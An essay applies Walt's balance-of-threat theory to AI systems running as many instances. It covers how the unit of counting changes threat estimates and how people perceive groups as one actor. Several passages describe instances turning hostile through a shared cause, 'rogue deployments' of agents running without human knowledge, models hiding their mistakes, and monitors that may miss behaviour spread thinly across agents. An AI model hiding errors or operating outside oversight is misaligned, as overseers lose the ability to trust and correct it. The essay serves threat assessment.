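# The Unitary-Actor Assumption and AI Systems That Run as Many Instances

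## Balance-of-threat theory and its assumption of a single adversary

Balance-of-threat theory explains how states choose their allies. Its central claim is that states ally against whichever power threatens them most, which need not be the strongest. The American political scientist Stephen Walt introduced the theory in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985) and expanded it into a book, *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). The theory belongs to realism, the school of international relations that explains states' behaviour mainly by their search for security in a world with no government above them.

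Advanced AI raises a version of Walt's question. If an AI system became powerful enough to endanger states, or people in general, would they recognise the threat and combine against it? The comparison with a rising state is difficult because a state has a name, a capital and a government, whereas an AI system can run as thousands or millions of copies at once, on computers with many different owners. Some of those copies may differ from the original or work together in groups. Observers could reasonably take this for one rising power, many small ones, or software with no aims of its own. Walt's theory gives little help in choosing among these interpretations, because it starts from a list of possible adversaries and predicts which of them states will oppose.

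### Balancing, bandwagoning and the four sources of threat

In Walt's account, a threatened state has two main options. It can balance by arming itself or finding allies against the threatening power, or it can bandwagon by aligning with that power. The 1985 article gives reasons to expect that states will mostly balance. A state that joins the dominant power has to trust it to stay benevolent. States also risk their own survival if they fail to curb a potential hegemon (a power able to dominate all the others) before it grows too strong. Finally, a state has more influence on the weaker side because its help matters more there.

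States do sometimes bandwagon, and Wikisum's notes on Walt, an old set of summaries by graduate students, list three circumstances in which he thought it likely: the state is much weaker than the threatening power, it has no allies available, or a war is already under way. A reader's 2010 notes on the book's second chapter add that states in wartime tend to join the likely winner, and that a power that looks unalterably aggressive should provoke balancing, presumably because appeasing it would achieve nothing.

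An aggressor's prospects depend heavily on whether other states bandwagon with it or balance against it. Walt (1988) points out in *Testing theories of alliance formation* that when states bandwagon, each conquest encourages others to join the winner, so empires grow easily. They also break up easily, since a minor setback can lead many allies to defect. When states balance, aggression increases the opposition.

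Walt parted from earlier realists over what it is that states balance against. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is a leading statement of balance-of-power theory, had written that secondary states flock to the weaker side because the stronger side is the one that threatens them. Walt kept the mechanism and put threat in the place of power. He broke threat into four factors:

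- Aggregate power: a state's total resources, such as population, industry and armed forces.
- Geographic proximity: a nearby power can usually do more harm than a distant one.
- Offensive capability: how far its forces suit attack and conquest.
- Aggressive intentions, as other states perceive them.

Walt offers no formula for combining the four factors, and concedes in the 1988 article that a balance of threats would be hard to measure, though he adds that the balance of power is too. His predictions differ most clearly from Waltz's on the fourth factor, perceived aggressiveness. If two states are equally powerful and one seems more aggressive, Walt expects others to align against that one. He tested the theory on the alliance policies of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan, and concluded that threat explained their choices better than power did. As one scholar's reading of four countries,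 this is useful support for the theory but well short of proof.

Germany before the two world wars illustrates the theory and shows how late balancing can come. In the decades before 1914, Germany's leaders ignored the possibility that France would ally with Russia, as it did in 1892, or that Britain would come to terms with Russia, as it did in 1907. *The Origins of Alliances* traces both events partly to Germany's own conduct. The resulting alignment looks odd if only strength is considered, because Britain, France and Russia controlled 27.9 per cent of world industrial production, against 19.2 per cent for Germany and Austria. After Russia had left the war and the United States had entered it, the Allied share reached 51.7 per cent. Walt's 1988 article argues that the alignment formed because Germany's aggressive actions had made it the more dangerous party, though it was weaker than its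 opponents.

A defender of plain balance-of-power theory can point out that Germany alone out-produced each of its European opponents, so Waltz would expect a coalition against it as the strongest single state on the Continent. Walt's figures count against Waltz only if one compares coalition with coalition. Even in this well-documented case, the conclusion depends partly on whether one treats individual states or coalitions as the sides.

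The Second World War is awkward for a different reason. Threat recognition (the point at which would-be opponents judge that a party endangers them and needs a response) came late even though the party was a single state under a single dictator. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1, but two of them entered the war only after Germany or its ally Japan had attacked them. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The Eurasian Century, Part III*, no balancing coalition was available in the 1930s, and the Soviet Union, which might have anchored one, was itself a radical revisionist power that wanted to change the existing order. Walt also calls the early response sluggish, which he attributes to confusion about Hitler's ultimate aims that events later dispelled.

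### Where the theory assumes one actor

Realists commonly make the unitary-actor assumption, which means they treat a state or other collective as one agent with one set of aims and one decision-maker. They know that governments contain ministries, parties and generals who disagree, but they set those disagreements aside to keep their theory simple enough to use.

Balance-of-threat theory applies the unitary-actor assumption both to the states that balance and to the power they balance against. Each balancing state has to notice a threat, settle on a response and carry it out. Critics have mostly questioned the assumption about these states. Randall Schweller, for example, traces failures to balance to disagreement among a state's own elites, according to E-International Relations' summary of his argument. The adversary's unity has received less attention. Assuming it distorts little in a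 case like Germany, whose armies marched under one high command in 1914, whatever the quarrels in Berlin.

Walt describes the adversary in the singular, writing in the 1988 article that states "balance against the most threatening state, rather than the most powerful". In a note, he adds that the theory's predictions depend on how threats are distributed, not on the absolute threat that any single state poses. The theory can therefore account for several threats of different sizes at once. But because it attributes each threat to a state, it is not obvious how it would account for a threat when there is a dispute over who poses it.

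Walt does consider what happens inside an adversary. In *Revolution and War* (1992), he argues that a revolution upsets the balance of threats because outsiders find the revolutionary state's power harder to measure and tend to exaggerate its hostility. This loosens the assumption of a single adversary, but only to a limited extent, because Walt still treats the new regime as one state whose strength and aims are uncertain to outsiders.

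Walt told the Fletcher Security Review that realist ideas help explain how empires, city-states and nation-states acted, so the theory might also apply to a new kind of actor. But empires and city-states had rulers who could send and receive envoys. Current work mostly deals with similar actors. Korolev (2024), in *The stadial model of alignment formation (SMAF)*, uses the balance of threat as one of three factors that explain how closely two states align. Walt (2026), in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, finds the world's reaction to Donald Trump's threats unsurprising, and so treats one man's statements as the conduct of a whole country. That shorthand is usually good enough for a state with a strong executive.

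Because the theory assumes a single adversary, it can also assume that observers are able to add up that adversary's resources, read its intentions, and deter it or bargain with it.

Calculating aggregate power means adding up resources, so an analyst must first decide whose resources to count. Factories and regiments belong in the same total if one decision-maker can direct them to one purpose, or if several decision-makers have agreed to act together. Otherwise, the total does not measure any actor's power. Walt's figure of 19.2 per cent combines Germany and Austria, which had separate emperors, presumably because they would fight as allies. Readers readily accept that addition because the alliance was public and the war confirmed it.

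Inferring intentions over time raises a similar problem. When German troops entered Prague in March 1939, observers could connect this with the Rhineland in 1936 and with Austria and the Sudetenland in 1938, and conclude that Hitler's aims went beyond gathering German speakers into one state. That inference is sound only if the same decision-maker was behind all four moves. If four unconnected governments had made them, observers could have learned very little from any one move about the intentions of the other three governments.

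Deterrence requires even more of the adversary. *Threat Analysis*, Lynette Long's student article on Russia and NATO, lists the usual conditions: the target must believe that the other side is able and willing to carry out its threat, must expect to lose more than it gains by defying it, and must have a credible assurance that it will escape punishment if it complies. These conditions assume a target that can understand the message, decide to comply and make its own forces obey. Suppose instead that the target is ten independent groups, and nine comply but the tenth attacks. If the deterring side punishes all ten, it breaks its assurance to the nine, who then have less reason to comply next time. Bargains fail in the same way when the party that signs cannot make the others comply.

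### How one AI system runs as many

Physically, a current AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights by training, a long computation that adjusts them little by little until the model does well on a very large body of text and on practice tasks. Training a leading model is expensive, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

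An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and its own context (the text and other material the model is currently working from). Two instances of one model share weights but not contexts, so neither has access to what the other is doing unless somebody connects them. One set of chips can serve many users at once from a single loaded file of weights, so "copy" here means a separate line of work more than a separate file.

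A developer that can train one powerful model can generally also run a great many instances of it. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) takes about 6*ND* basic operations, and producing one token afterwards takes about 2*N*. The computers that trained the model could therefore produce about 3*D* tokens in the time that training took. For example, if *D* were 15 trillion and training took 100 days, the same computers could produce 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or about 5 million a second. That is enough for roughly 100,000 instances at 50 tokens a second each. Real figures vary a lot, partly because long contexts take extra computation and chips are often less efficient at generating text than at training, but the estimate gives the rough scale.

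These instances need not stay identical. A fine-tune is a variant made by training an existing model further, usually on much less data, to give it a speciality or a different manner, or to stop it refusing certain requests. The base model, its copies and its fine-tunes together make up a model family. Control of the family depends on who has the weights. A developer that keeps them on its own servers and rents out access can shut off every instance. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter them, and the developer cannot recall them.

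Many instances now work as agents. An agent has a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and acts in a series of steps instead of answering once. Agents can message each other, divide up a task and start more agents. A group of cooperating agents may consist of instances of one model or mix models from competing developers.

An observer applying Walt's theory to AI systems must first decide what to count as one actor. The options include a single instance, a deployment (all the instances that one organisation runs for one purpose), a model family, a developer, the state behind the developer, and AI as a whole. The observer cannot decide by shared weights alone, because two instances with identical weights may be working for opposite sides in a lawsuit, and two unrelated models may be carrying out parts of the same plan.

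### Unity in fact and perceived unity

The systems' actual unity is easy to confuse with their perceived unity. Actual unity is the extent to which the systems pursue common aims and coordinate their actions, and perceived unity is the extent to which observers believe they do. Perceived unity can be high or low regardless of actual unity, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Observers see one actor | Observers see many separate systems |
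|---|---|---|
| The systems share aims and coordinate | Correct recognition. Walt's theory applies much as he wrote it. | Missed unity. Observers judge each system alone, find each one minor, and oppose the whole late or never. |
| The systems do not share aims or coordinate | False unity. Observers add up resources that nobody commands and prepare against an actor that does not exist. | Correct separation. Observers deal with each system, or each owner, on its own account. |

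If no observer recognizes that many AI systems are acting as a single adversary, states would not balance against it, even if the systems together rated high on all four factors. A state might have ample means and willing allies and still do nothing.

A government that mistakes separate parties for a single adversary directs threats at a party that cannot receive them and punishes systems or owners that had no part in the offence. It may also create the united enemy it feared, because treating unconnected parties as one enemy gives them a reason to cooperate. Germany's leaders helped to create a hostile alignment that they had thought impossible. Visible similarity is also an unreliable guide to who is acting with whom. The 1985 article warns that ideological movements that insist on tight central authority are more likely to produce conflict than cooperation.

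The table simplifies these situations. Systems can coordinate on one task and on nothing else, and instances that have been separate for months can begin to act together once they can exchange messages. Perceived unity also varies by observer, so two governments looking at the same AI systems may put them in different columns. Even if both choose the left-hand column, they may name different actors, with one blaming the model and the other the company that built it.

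## How the unit of counting changes the size of the threat

The unit of counting is whatever an observer treats as one actor. Each of Walt's four factors changes with this unit, so two governments that name different actors will probably disagree about how dangerous the actor is, even if they have the same information. The table applies the factors to five possible units.

| Unit | Aggregate power | Offensive capability | Proximity | Intentions |
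|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Roughly one worker's output, on some tasks | Whatever its tools and passwords allow | Close to one user | The current user's instructions |
| Deployment | The output of all the operator's instances | The access the operator has granted | Inside one organisation | The operator's purpose |
| Model family | Every copy and fine-tune, whoever runs it | That of the most dangerous variant | Inside many economies at once | Tendencies that all copies share from training |
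| Developer | Its chips, staff, money and unreleased models | Its best model without restrictions | The country where it has its offices and data centres | Company strategy and public statements |
| AI as a whole | All the computing power that runs AI | Every attacker, with many defenders on the other side | Everywhere | None that an observer could name |

### Aggregate power

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the agents it uses to develop its own AI in a September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes the company's count of "approximately 30,000 AI agents" working "at any one time" on its most-used internal platform in August. That count excludes agents run by Anthropic's customers and by other companies.

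OpenAI measures how long agents run instead of how many there are. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August, counting eight hours as a workday. This figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 30,000. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that agents now delegate dozens of tasks to sub-agents, so even a count of agents depends on whether sub-agents are included. An agent with 24 sub-agents could count as one or as 25.

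For a whole developer, the numbers are far larger and much less certain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, a calculation from October 2025 by a research group that tracks AI progress, starts from an estimate that OpenAI's models produce about 19 trillion tokens a day. Epoch then converts tokens into workers in two ways:

- A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens. Dividing by that gives about 80 million workers.
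- On a set of software tasks, the model GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do what takes a person a full day. Dividing by those figures gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

Epoch's combined estimate is 7 million "workers", with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and it applies only to tasks that AI can already do. A "worker" is a different unit from an instance. At the 50 tokens a second assumed earlier, 19 trillion tokens a day would keep about 4.4 million instances running continuously.

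Counting by developer still leaves out a large part of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit), and OpenAI's share at the end of 2025 at somewhat over a tenth. Users of the rest probably include smaller developers and people running models with published weights. In September 2026, Epoch released a tool, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), that estimates the computing power of only five leading developers. That limit is sensible for studying those companies, but it makes the tool a poor basis for estimating the size of AI as a whole.

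The choice to count by model family or by developer can determine whether an observer sees any change. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by a further 59.2 per cent. Researchers moved much of that capacity to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of Astra's loss. A count by model family would therefore have shown a steep fall in Astra's resources, but a count by developer would have shown almost no change.

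### Offensive capability

Walt's third factor, offensive power, is easier to judge for armies because their equipment limits what they can do; a fortress, for example, cannot invade anyone. How much harm an AI instance can do depends on the model's skill and on the instance's current tools, passwords and network access. Its operator can change those tools and permissions in seconds. A chatbot that only answers questions may have the same weights as an agent with administrator access to an electricity company. Only the agent is dangerous if each instance is judged separately, but if the family is judged as a whole, both belong to something that could become dangerous wherever somebody grants it access.

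Running many instances can also make up for a low success rate. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt to break into a network succeeds once in 1,000 tries. One instance making one attempt is hardly a threat, but if 1,000 instances each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. An official who assessed each instance separately would rate them all as minor threats. Defenders can also run many instances to find the weaknesses first, so having more instances favours attackers only if enough of them are attacking.

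Some evaluators use a unit that does not fit neatly into the table's categories. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, looks at the "rogue deployment", which its *Progress Report* (2026) defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. Such a set could matter most to the size of the threat even if it were a tiny part of a company's official deployment.

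### Proximity

A state's neighbours usually feel threatened by it first, so geography helps predict which states will balance against it. Being near an AI system could mean being near the data centre that houses its chips, the computers on which an instance acts, or the people who can order it to stop. Each could be in a different country.

For direct harm, what matters most is where an instance acts, and the leading models already act inside many of the economies that might have to oppose them. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 examined how businesses use Claude through its API, which lets a company's own software call the model. It found that 77 per cent of these uses followed automation patterns, in which the customer hands over a task instead of working through it with the model.

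An observer who counts instances will see each one as close to a single customer and irrelevant to everyone else. If the observer counts model families instead, the same system is present in dozens of countries on the same day. Proximity then loses much of its predictive value, because a factor that is high for every state cannot explain why one state balances before another. Proximity still varies somewhat, since a country whose banks and ministries depend on a model is closer to it than a country that bans it, but this variation follows adoption more than geography. Geography matters again if the observer counts developers, because a company has its headquarters in a particular state, which may be an ally or a rival.

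This nearness also makes opposition harder. When France armed against Germany before 1914, French offices did not depend on German soldiers to do their paperwork. A government that moves against a widely used model family may have to interrupt its own banks, hospitals and software firms, and some of them will object. The same instances add to both the power the government fears and the economic strength it would need to balance against that power. Counting them on only one side overstates that side's strength.

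Dependence doesn't rule out balancing. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other before 1914 and still went to war. Closeness can also help the threatened state, because a government can send inspectors to a data centre on its own soil or cut off the electricity, which it can't do to a neighbour's army. A country with many data centres and few dependent firms is therefore in a much stronger position than one with many dependent firms and no data centres, although both are "near" the same AI.

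### Intentions

An instance usually works towards what its user asks for, so different instances have different aims. Anthropic's research on its coding agent, Claude Code, sorts sessions by goal into nine kinds of work, including fixing something broken, understanding an existing system and directing other agents. An observer who watches one session mostly learns about the person who started it.

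Copies share tendencies from training. If a model tends to hide its mistakes when a task goes badly, its unmodified copies will probably tend to do the same, whatever their users want. One instance's behaviour can be good evidence about the other copies. It is weaker evidence about the developer's aims, because training can produce tendencies the developer didn't want.

The unit of counting also affects how alarming a record of misbehaviour looks. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that an automated check screened more than a billion decisions by Anthropic's agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. That rate is close to zero for a single instance, but across the whole deployment it means more than 21,000 blocked actions in a month, or nearly 700 a day. Neither figure measures hostility, since such a check presumably also stops honest errors and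 harmless actions.

Anthropic seems to recognise that reviewing agents one at a time could miss something. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes monitoring meant to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human. Those 50 might contain little trace of a pattern spread thinly over thousands of transcripts.

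### Forty deployments below the line

In a hypothetical example, governments respond to any actor with 100 or more units of power and ignore anything smaller. There are 40 deployments with 10 units each. Ten operators run four deployments each, and 25 deployments use model A while the other 15 use model B.

| Unit of counting | Number of actors | Power of each | Actors that trigger a response |
|---|---|---|---|
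| Deployment | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Operator | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Model family | 2 | 250 and 150 | 2 |
| AI as a whole | 1 | 400 | 1 |

The total is 400 units in every row, yet governments that count by deployment or by operator do nothing. They would still do nothing if the number of deployments doubled to 80, because each new deployment would be as small as the others.

Real governments don't have a fixed line, but the result holds without one if concern rises faster than power. For example, if concern rises with the square of power, 40 deployments with 10 units of power each cause 40 × 10² = 4,000 units of concern, while a single actor with all 400 units of power causes 400² = 160,000, or 40 times as much. If concern rose exactly in proportion to power, dividing the total would make no difference. Concern plausibly does rise faster than power, because a large actor can do things that no small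 one can and because officials tend to spend their limited time on the biggest problem.

Governments that count by deployment could still be right to do nothing. If the 40 deployments are unrelated, they pose only small, separate problems. Much depends on whether something could make them all dangerous at once.

### A thousand instances and a shared cause

In another invented example, 1,000 instances each have a 1 per cent chance of turning hostile. The expected number of hostile instances is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 however the chances are related, but the worst case depends on that relationship. The table compares three arrangements. In the middle one, the instances belong to ten model families of 100, and each family turns hostile as a whole or not at all.

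| What drives the chances | Expected number hostile | Chance that none turns hostile | Chance that 100 or more do | Chance that all 1,000 do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate cause for each instance | 10 | 0.004% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| A separate cause for each family of 100 | 10 | 90.4% | 9.6% | Practically zero |
| One cause for all | 10 | 99% | 1% | 1% |

If 100 hostile instances could do serious damage and ten could not, an observer who assumes independence will see almost no danger, while one who allows for a shared cause will see a real one. Even a weak correlation greatly increases the variation in how many instances turn hostile. If each of *n* instances has probability *p* of turning hostile, and every pair has the same correlation *ρ*, the variance of the number that turn hostile is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. With 1,000 instances and a 1 per cent chance,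 the standard deviation (the square root of the variance, which measures how far the number typically strays from its mean of ten) is about 3 if *ρ* is 0, about 32 if *ρ* is 0.1, and about 99 if *ρ* is 1.

Many instances could fail together because of a flaw from training, a faulty update, or an intruder who gains control of the servers. Nobody has measured how strongly failures are correlated across instances, and copies of one model that face different tasks may fail at different times. Instances that turn hostile together would not necessarily cooperate afterwards, but that is a separate dispute.

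In this example, a shared cause also makes early warning harder. If the causes are separate, at least one instance will almost certainly turn hostile, and observers can learn from small cases. If all instances share one cause, there is a 99 per cent chance that observers will see nothing, so a clean record is only weak evidence that there is no common flaw.

### Why growth in numbers is easy to miss

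Most published tests of AI measure how well a model does on a task. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that the model Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Both results describe what a model can do on a task, and they would be the same whether ten copies of it existed or ten million.

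The number of copies can grow with the supply of chips, without any change in the model. Before June 2026, total agent running time in OpenAI's research organisation was still below total human working time. By mid-August, it was about three times as high. Better models probably encouraged researchers to use more agents, but test scores would not have shown how large the increase was. *When AI builds itself* similarly says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this requires evidence from inside the companies.

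Outsiders get only part of that evidence. METR had unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Chips are easier to check, and Anthropic calls computing power one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. But outsiders who count chips learn how many instances could run, and little about how many are running or for whom.

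Forecasters have long expected AI systems to run in very large numbers. *Counting AGIs* collects earlier estimates, including researcher Tom Davidson's suggestion of 3 million parallel copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's "perhaps 100 million human-equivalents" once AI can match people generally. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6 per cent of its computing power. These figures are speculative and assume models much more capable than those available when the estimates were made, but they show how fast the total could grow once a model is good enough to be worth copying. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, on a July 2025 expert workshop, calls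 increasingly automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise", though the experts disagreed about how likely the extreme scenarios were.

### When adding up overstates the threat

A large total can be as misleading as a small one. The 400 units in the threshold example measure one actor's power only if they can be used together, and the same is true of a state's factories and regiments.

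Some of the units may also cancel out. If the 25 deployments of model A attacked networks that the 15 deployments of model B were defending, the attackers' 250 units would face 150 units of resistance. Subtracting one from the other, which is crude but better than adding them, leaves 100 units, a quarter of the original total.

Instances that do work together can still get in one another's way because they share limited resources. In AI research, one of these is computing power. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon* points out that a company running AI researchers has to take chips away from the experiments those researchers want to do. It argues that if an AI researcher's ideas are no better than the best human's, the company should run no copies and use the chips for experiments. Human attention is also limited. At OpenAI, people had to step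 in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

Amdahl's law, a standard formula from computing, estimates how much a bottleneck limits the gain from adding workers. If a share *f* of a job can be divided among *n* workers and the rest cannot, the job gets done 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast. With *f* at 80 per cent, ten workers make it about 3.6 times as fast, a hundred make it about 4.8 times as fast, and 30,000 make it just under five times as fast.

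Anthropic's real gain appears to be smaller than that. According to Globaia's summary of METR's assessment, METR's best guess is that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speedup. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Doubling a leading developer's rate of progress is a large effect, but it is far smaller than one would predict by counting 30,000 agents as 30,000 additional researchers.

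## What makes people see a group as one actor

People who encounter an AI system usually see part of it, get an impression of one thing or of many, and reason from that impression without first considering the different ways to count. Social psychologists use the term entitativity for the extent to which people perceive a collection as a single entity. They have studied it in human groups for decades, and more recently in groups of robots and chatbots.

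### Campbell's cues

The American psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the term in 1958 and defined it as "the degree of having the nature of an entity, of having real existence". He drew on Gestalt psychology, a school of research on perception which held that people tend to see separate dots as one figure when the dots are close together, look alike or move in the same direction. Campbell suggested that people perceive social groups in much the same way, using cues such as these:

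- Similarity: the members look or behave alike.
- Proximity: the members are close together.
- Common fate: the same things happen to all of them at the same time.
- A clear boundary: outsiders can easily tell who belongs.

Entitativity is a matter of degree. *Perceiving one's nation* (Sacchi, Castano and Brauer, 2008) contrasts a queue at a bank, which is hardly a group, with a football team. It also notes that Campbell's definition concerned how unified a group actually is, whereas most later researchers have measured how unified people perceive it to be.

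Later work added to Campbell's list. *We are one and I like it* (Castano, Yzerbyt and Bourguignon, 2003) cites research by Lickel and colleagues in which a collection seemed more like a group when its members interacted often and shared goals and outcomes. It also cites McGarty and colleagues, who found that varied groups seemed less unified, as expected, but did not find the same for large groups. If size also made no difference in very large collections, a million copies of a model would look no less like one actor than a thousand copies. This is only a possibility, because McGarty's team did not study anything on that scale.

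Castano, Yzerbyt and Bourguignon then tested how four cues affected Europeans' attachment to the European Union (EU). In their first study, 60 undergraduates in Belgium watched 16 minutes of an EU film about Europeans' common past and future. On a seven-point scale, identification with the EU rose by 0.83 points among the 20 students with moderate attitudes to it, by 0.46 among the 20 who already liked it, and by a negligible 0.10 among the 20 who disliked it. Because something else in the film might have caused the rise, all 146 students in the second study received the same facts about the member states, but half had to look for similarities and half for differences. In another study, some participants were told that the EU's eastern borders were settled and others that the borders were still under debate.

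Across the four studies, people with moderate attitudes identified more with the EU when it looked more like a single entity, while people with stronger views changed much less or not at all. These results are about attachment to one's own group, so they are not direct evidence about threats. But they suggest that the instructions people receive can change how unified a group seems, even when the facts about the group stay the same.

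### When apparent unity makes a group look dangerous

Abelson, Dasgupta and colleagues (1998) ran three studies on how people judge groups and individuals. In the first, participants read a story in which either four people acted together or one person did the same things alone. Participants who had been exposed to the word "they" beforehand judged the four people more harshly than the lone person, while those exposed to "he" judged the lone person more harshly.

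In the second study, Korean participants said how they would respond to racial insults. When one person had insulted them, such as a waitress who snubbed them, they preferred a personal response such as getting angry. When a gang of white youths had taunted them, they preferred a collective response such as a petition. When people think a group is responsible, they may therefore choose a different kind of remedy, as well as feel a different level of concern.

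In the third study, participants saw pictures of greebles, unfamiliar creatures with a vaguely human shape. The greebles in a picture either looked alike or differed, and either stood close together or were scattered. Participants judged them more negatively when they looked alike or stood close together. Since participants had no history with greebles, appearance alone seems to have made the difference.

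Castano, Sacchi and Gries (2003), in *The perception of the other in international relations*, came much closer to Walt's subject. In two studies with American citizens, they made the EU look more or less like a single entity, using a different method in each study, and asked how harmful its actions were. When the EU looked more unified, participants who already saw it as more of an enemy judged its actions more harmful, while those who saw it as more of an ally judged them less harmful.

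Perceived unity therefore polarised opinion. An average can hide this polarisation. Suppose half of a population sees the EU as an enemy and half as an ally, and everyone rates its harmfulness from 1 to 7.

| How the EU looks | Rating by those who see an enemy | Rating by those who see an ally | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosely joined | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Unified | 5.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 3 |

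The ratings in the table follow the equation *H* = 4 + 0.5*e* + *eu*, where *H* is perceived harm, *e* is +1 for an enemy and −1 for an ally, and *u* is 1 if the EU looks unified and 0 if it does not. Perceived unity has no effect of its own because *u* appears only when multiplied by *e*, so the rating stays at 4 for someone with no opinion either way (*e* = 0). A pollster who looked only at the average rating would wrongly conclude that perceived unity made no difference, though the real effect may not be this symmetrical.

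In balance-of-threat theory, then, perceived unity alone need not cause alarm. It seems to magnify the intentions an observer already attributes to the other side. If all governments came to believe that a large set of AI systems was one actor, those that already distrusted the systems would probably worry more, and those that considered them helpful might worry less.

A unified ally may be more reassuring because, as Sacchi and colleagues argue, people see a unified group as able to form intentions and carry out plans. They surveyed 46 students at Ohio State University about the United States and 81 students in Milan about Italy. American students who saw their country as more unified also attributed clearer intentions to it and felt safer from outside threats, and the pattern among the Italians was similar. These findings were correlational, and the American measure of intentions was rough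 because its two questions correlated only weakly (0.27). A third study varied unity directly, using a fictitious role-play. Participants felt safer and saw less of a threat from an outside group when their own group looked more unified.

This explanation fits the EU result. If unity makes a group seem more capable of carrying out its plans, it should make a friendly group more reassuring and a hostile group more threatening. The third study also suggests that the unity of the threatened side matters. Governments that are confident of acting together might worry less about the same AI systems than governments that expect to face them alone.

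The greeble study is harder to reconcile with the EU studies, because participants judged similar greebles more harshly despite having no reason to regard them as enemies. Perhaps people are slightly suspicious of strange creatures by default, and unity magnifies that suspicion too. Most governments already have opinions about the leading AI developers, and many use their products, so the EU is the better comparison for existing systems, though greebles may be a better one for an unfamiliar system that appears suddenly.

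### One mind or many

When people attribute a mind to a group, they tend to see less of a mind in its members. Four small online experiments with human groups and animated fish examined this trade-off. In the first, 24 people rated 20 groups, including McDonald's, the US Marine Corps and all Facebook users, on whether the group had a mind of its own and whether its average member did. Across the 20 groups, the two ratings correlated at −0.60.

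Another of the experiments varied how close-knit a group seemed. In it, 62 people read descriptions of student clubs. In one version, the members of the drama club came from around the world and lived all over the city. In another, they all came from Ypsilanti, Michigan, and shared a house. On a seven-point scale, close-knit clubs were rated 4.48 for group mind, against 3.15 for loose ones. Members of close-knit clubs were rated 5.43 for individual mind, lower than the 6.05 for members of loose clubs but still higher than the rating for the close-knit club itself.

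The effect was much larger with fish. Twenty-five people watched one animation of identical fish swimming in a coordinated way and another of fish of different sizes swimming separately. They rated the coordinated group's mind at 4.72 and its average member's mind at 2.52. For the uncoordinated fish, the ratings were 3.36 and 5.16. Participants also held the average fish in the coordinated group more responsible for what the group did and less responsible for its own actions.

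If this carries over to AI, an official who sees thousands of instances as one mind may pay less attention to what each instance was asked to do, and may blame harmless instances for what others did. The evidence for that is weak because it comes from 25 people watching cartoon fish, but AI instances are like the fish in at least one way, since people do not start out thinking of each one as an individual.

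### Robots that look and sound alike

*Threatening Flocks and Mindful Snowflakes* (Fraune, Nishiwaki and colleagues, 2017) compared responses to single robots, diverse groups and uniform groups among participants in the United States and Japan. The researchers chose these countries because Japanese culture puts more emphasis on groups, which might change how people respond to uniformity. Participants viewed uniform groups more negatively than single robots and found them more threatening than diverse groups. They attributed more mind to diverse groups than to single robots and were more willing to interact with them. The results were similar in both countries, so they are less likely to be specific to American culture.

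People sometimes respond better to robots that seem unified. In *You Had Me at Hello*, Bejarano, Reig and colleagues cite other research in which people working cooperatively with robots viewed them more favourably, and were more willing to interact with them, when the group seemed more unified. This resembles the EU result, since people cooperating with robots have some reason to see them as allies. The comparison is loose because the researchers studied different robots in different situations.

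Bejarano and colleagues also examined what makes several robots seem like one. They showed 166 people short animated storyboards in which three robots introduced themselves at a help desk. Each person watched seven of the 42 storyboards. The researchers used participants' answers to give each group an entitativity score from 0 to 100.

| Cue | Version that suggested several robots | Score | Version that suggested one | Score |
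|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and voice | Different for each robot | 54.0 | The same for all three | 79.9 |
| Speaking | Each robot in turn | 68.6 | All at once | 84.2 |
| Reference to self | "I am" | 65.9 | "We are" | 86.7 |
| Type of name | A human name for each robot | 52.5 | A descriptive group name, such as "Help Desk" | 88.4 |

When the robots had the same name and voice, about 27 per cent of the relationships participants described between them amounted to the robots being literally one entity, compared with 2 per cent when names and voices differed. The storyboards did not include every combination of cues, so the scores don't measure each cue's separate effect very precisely.

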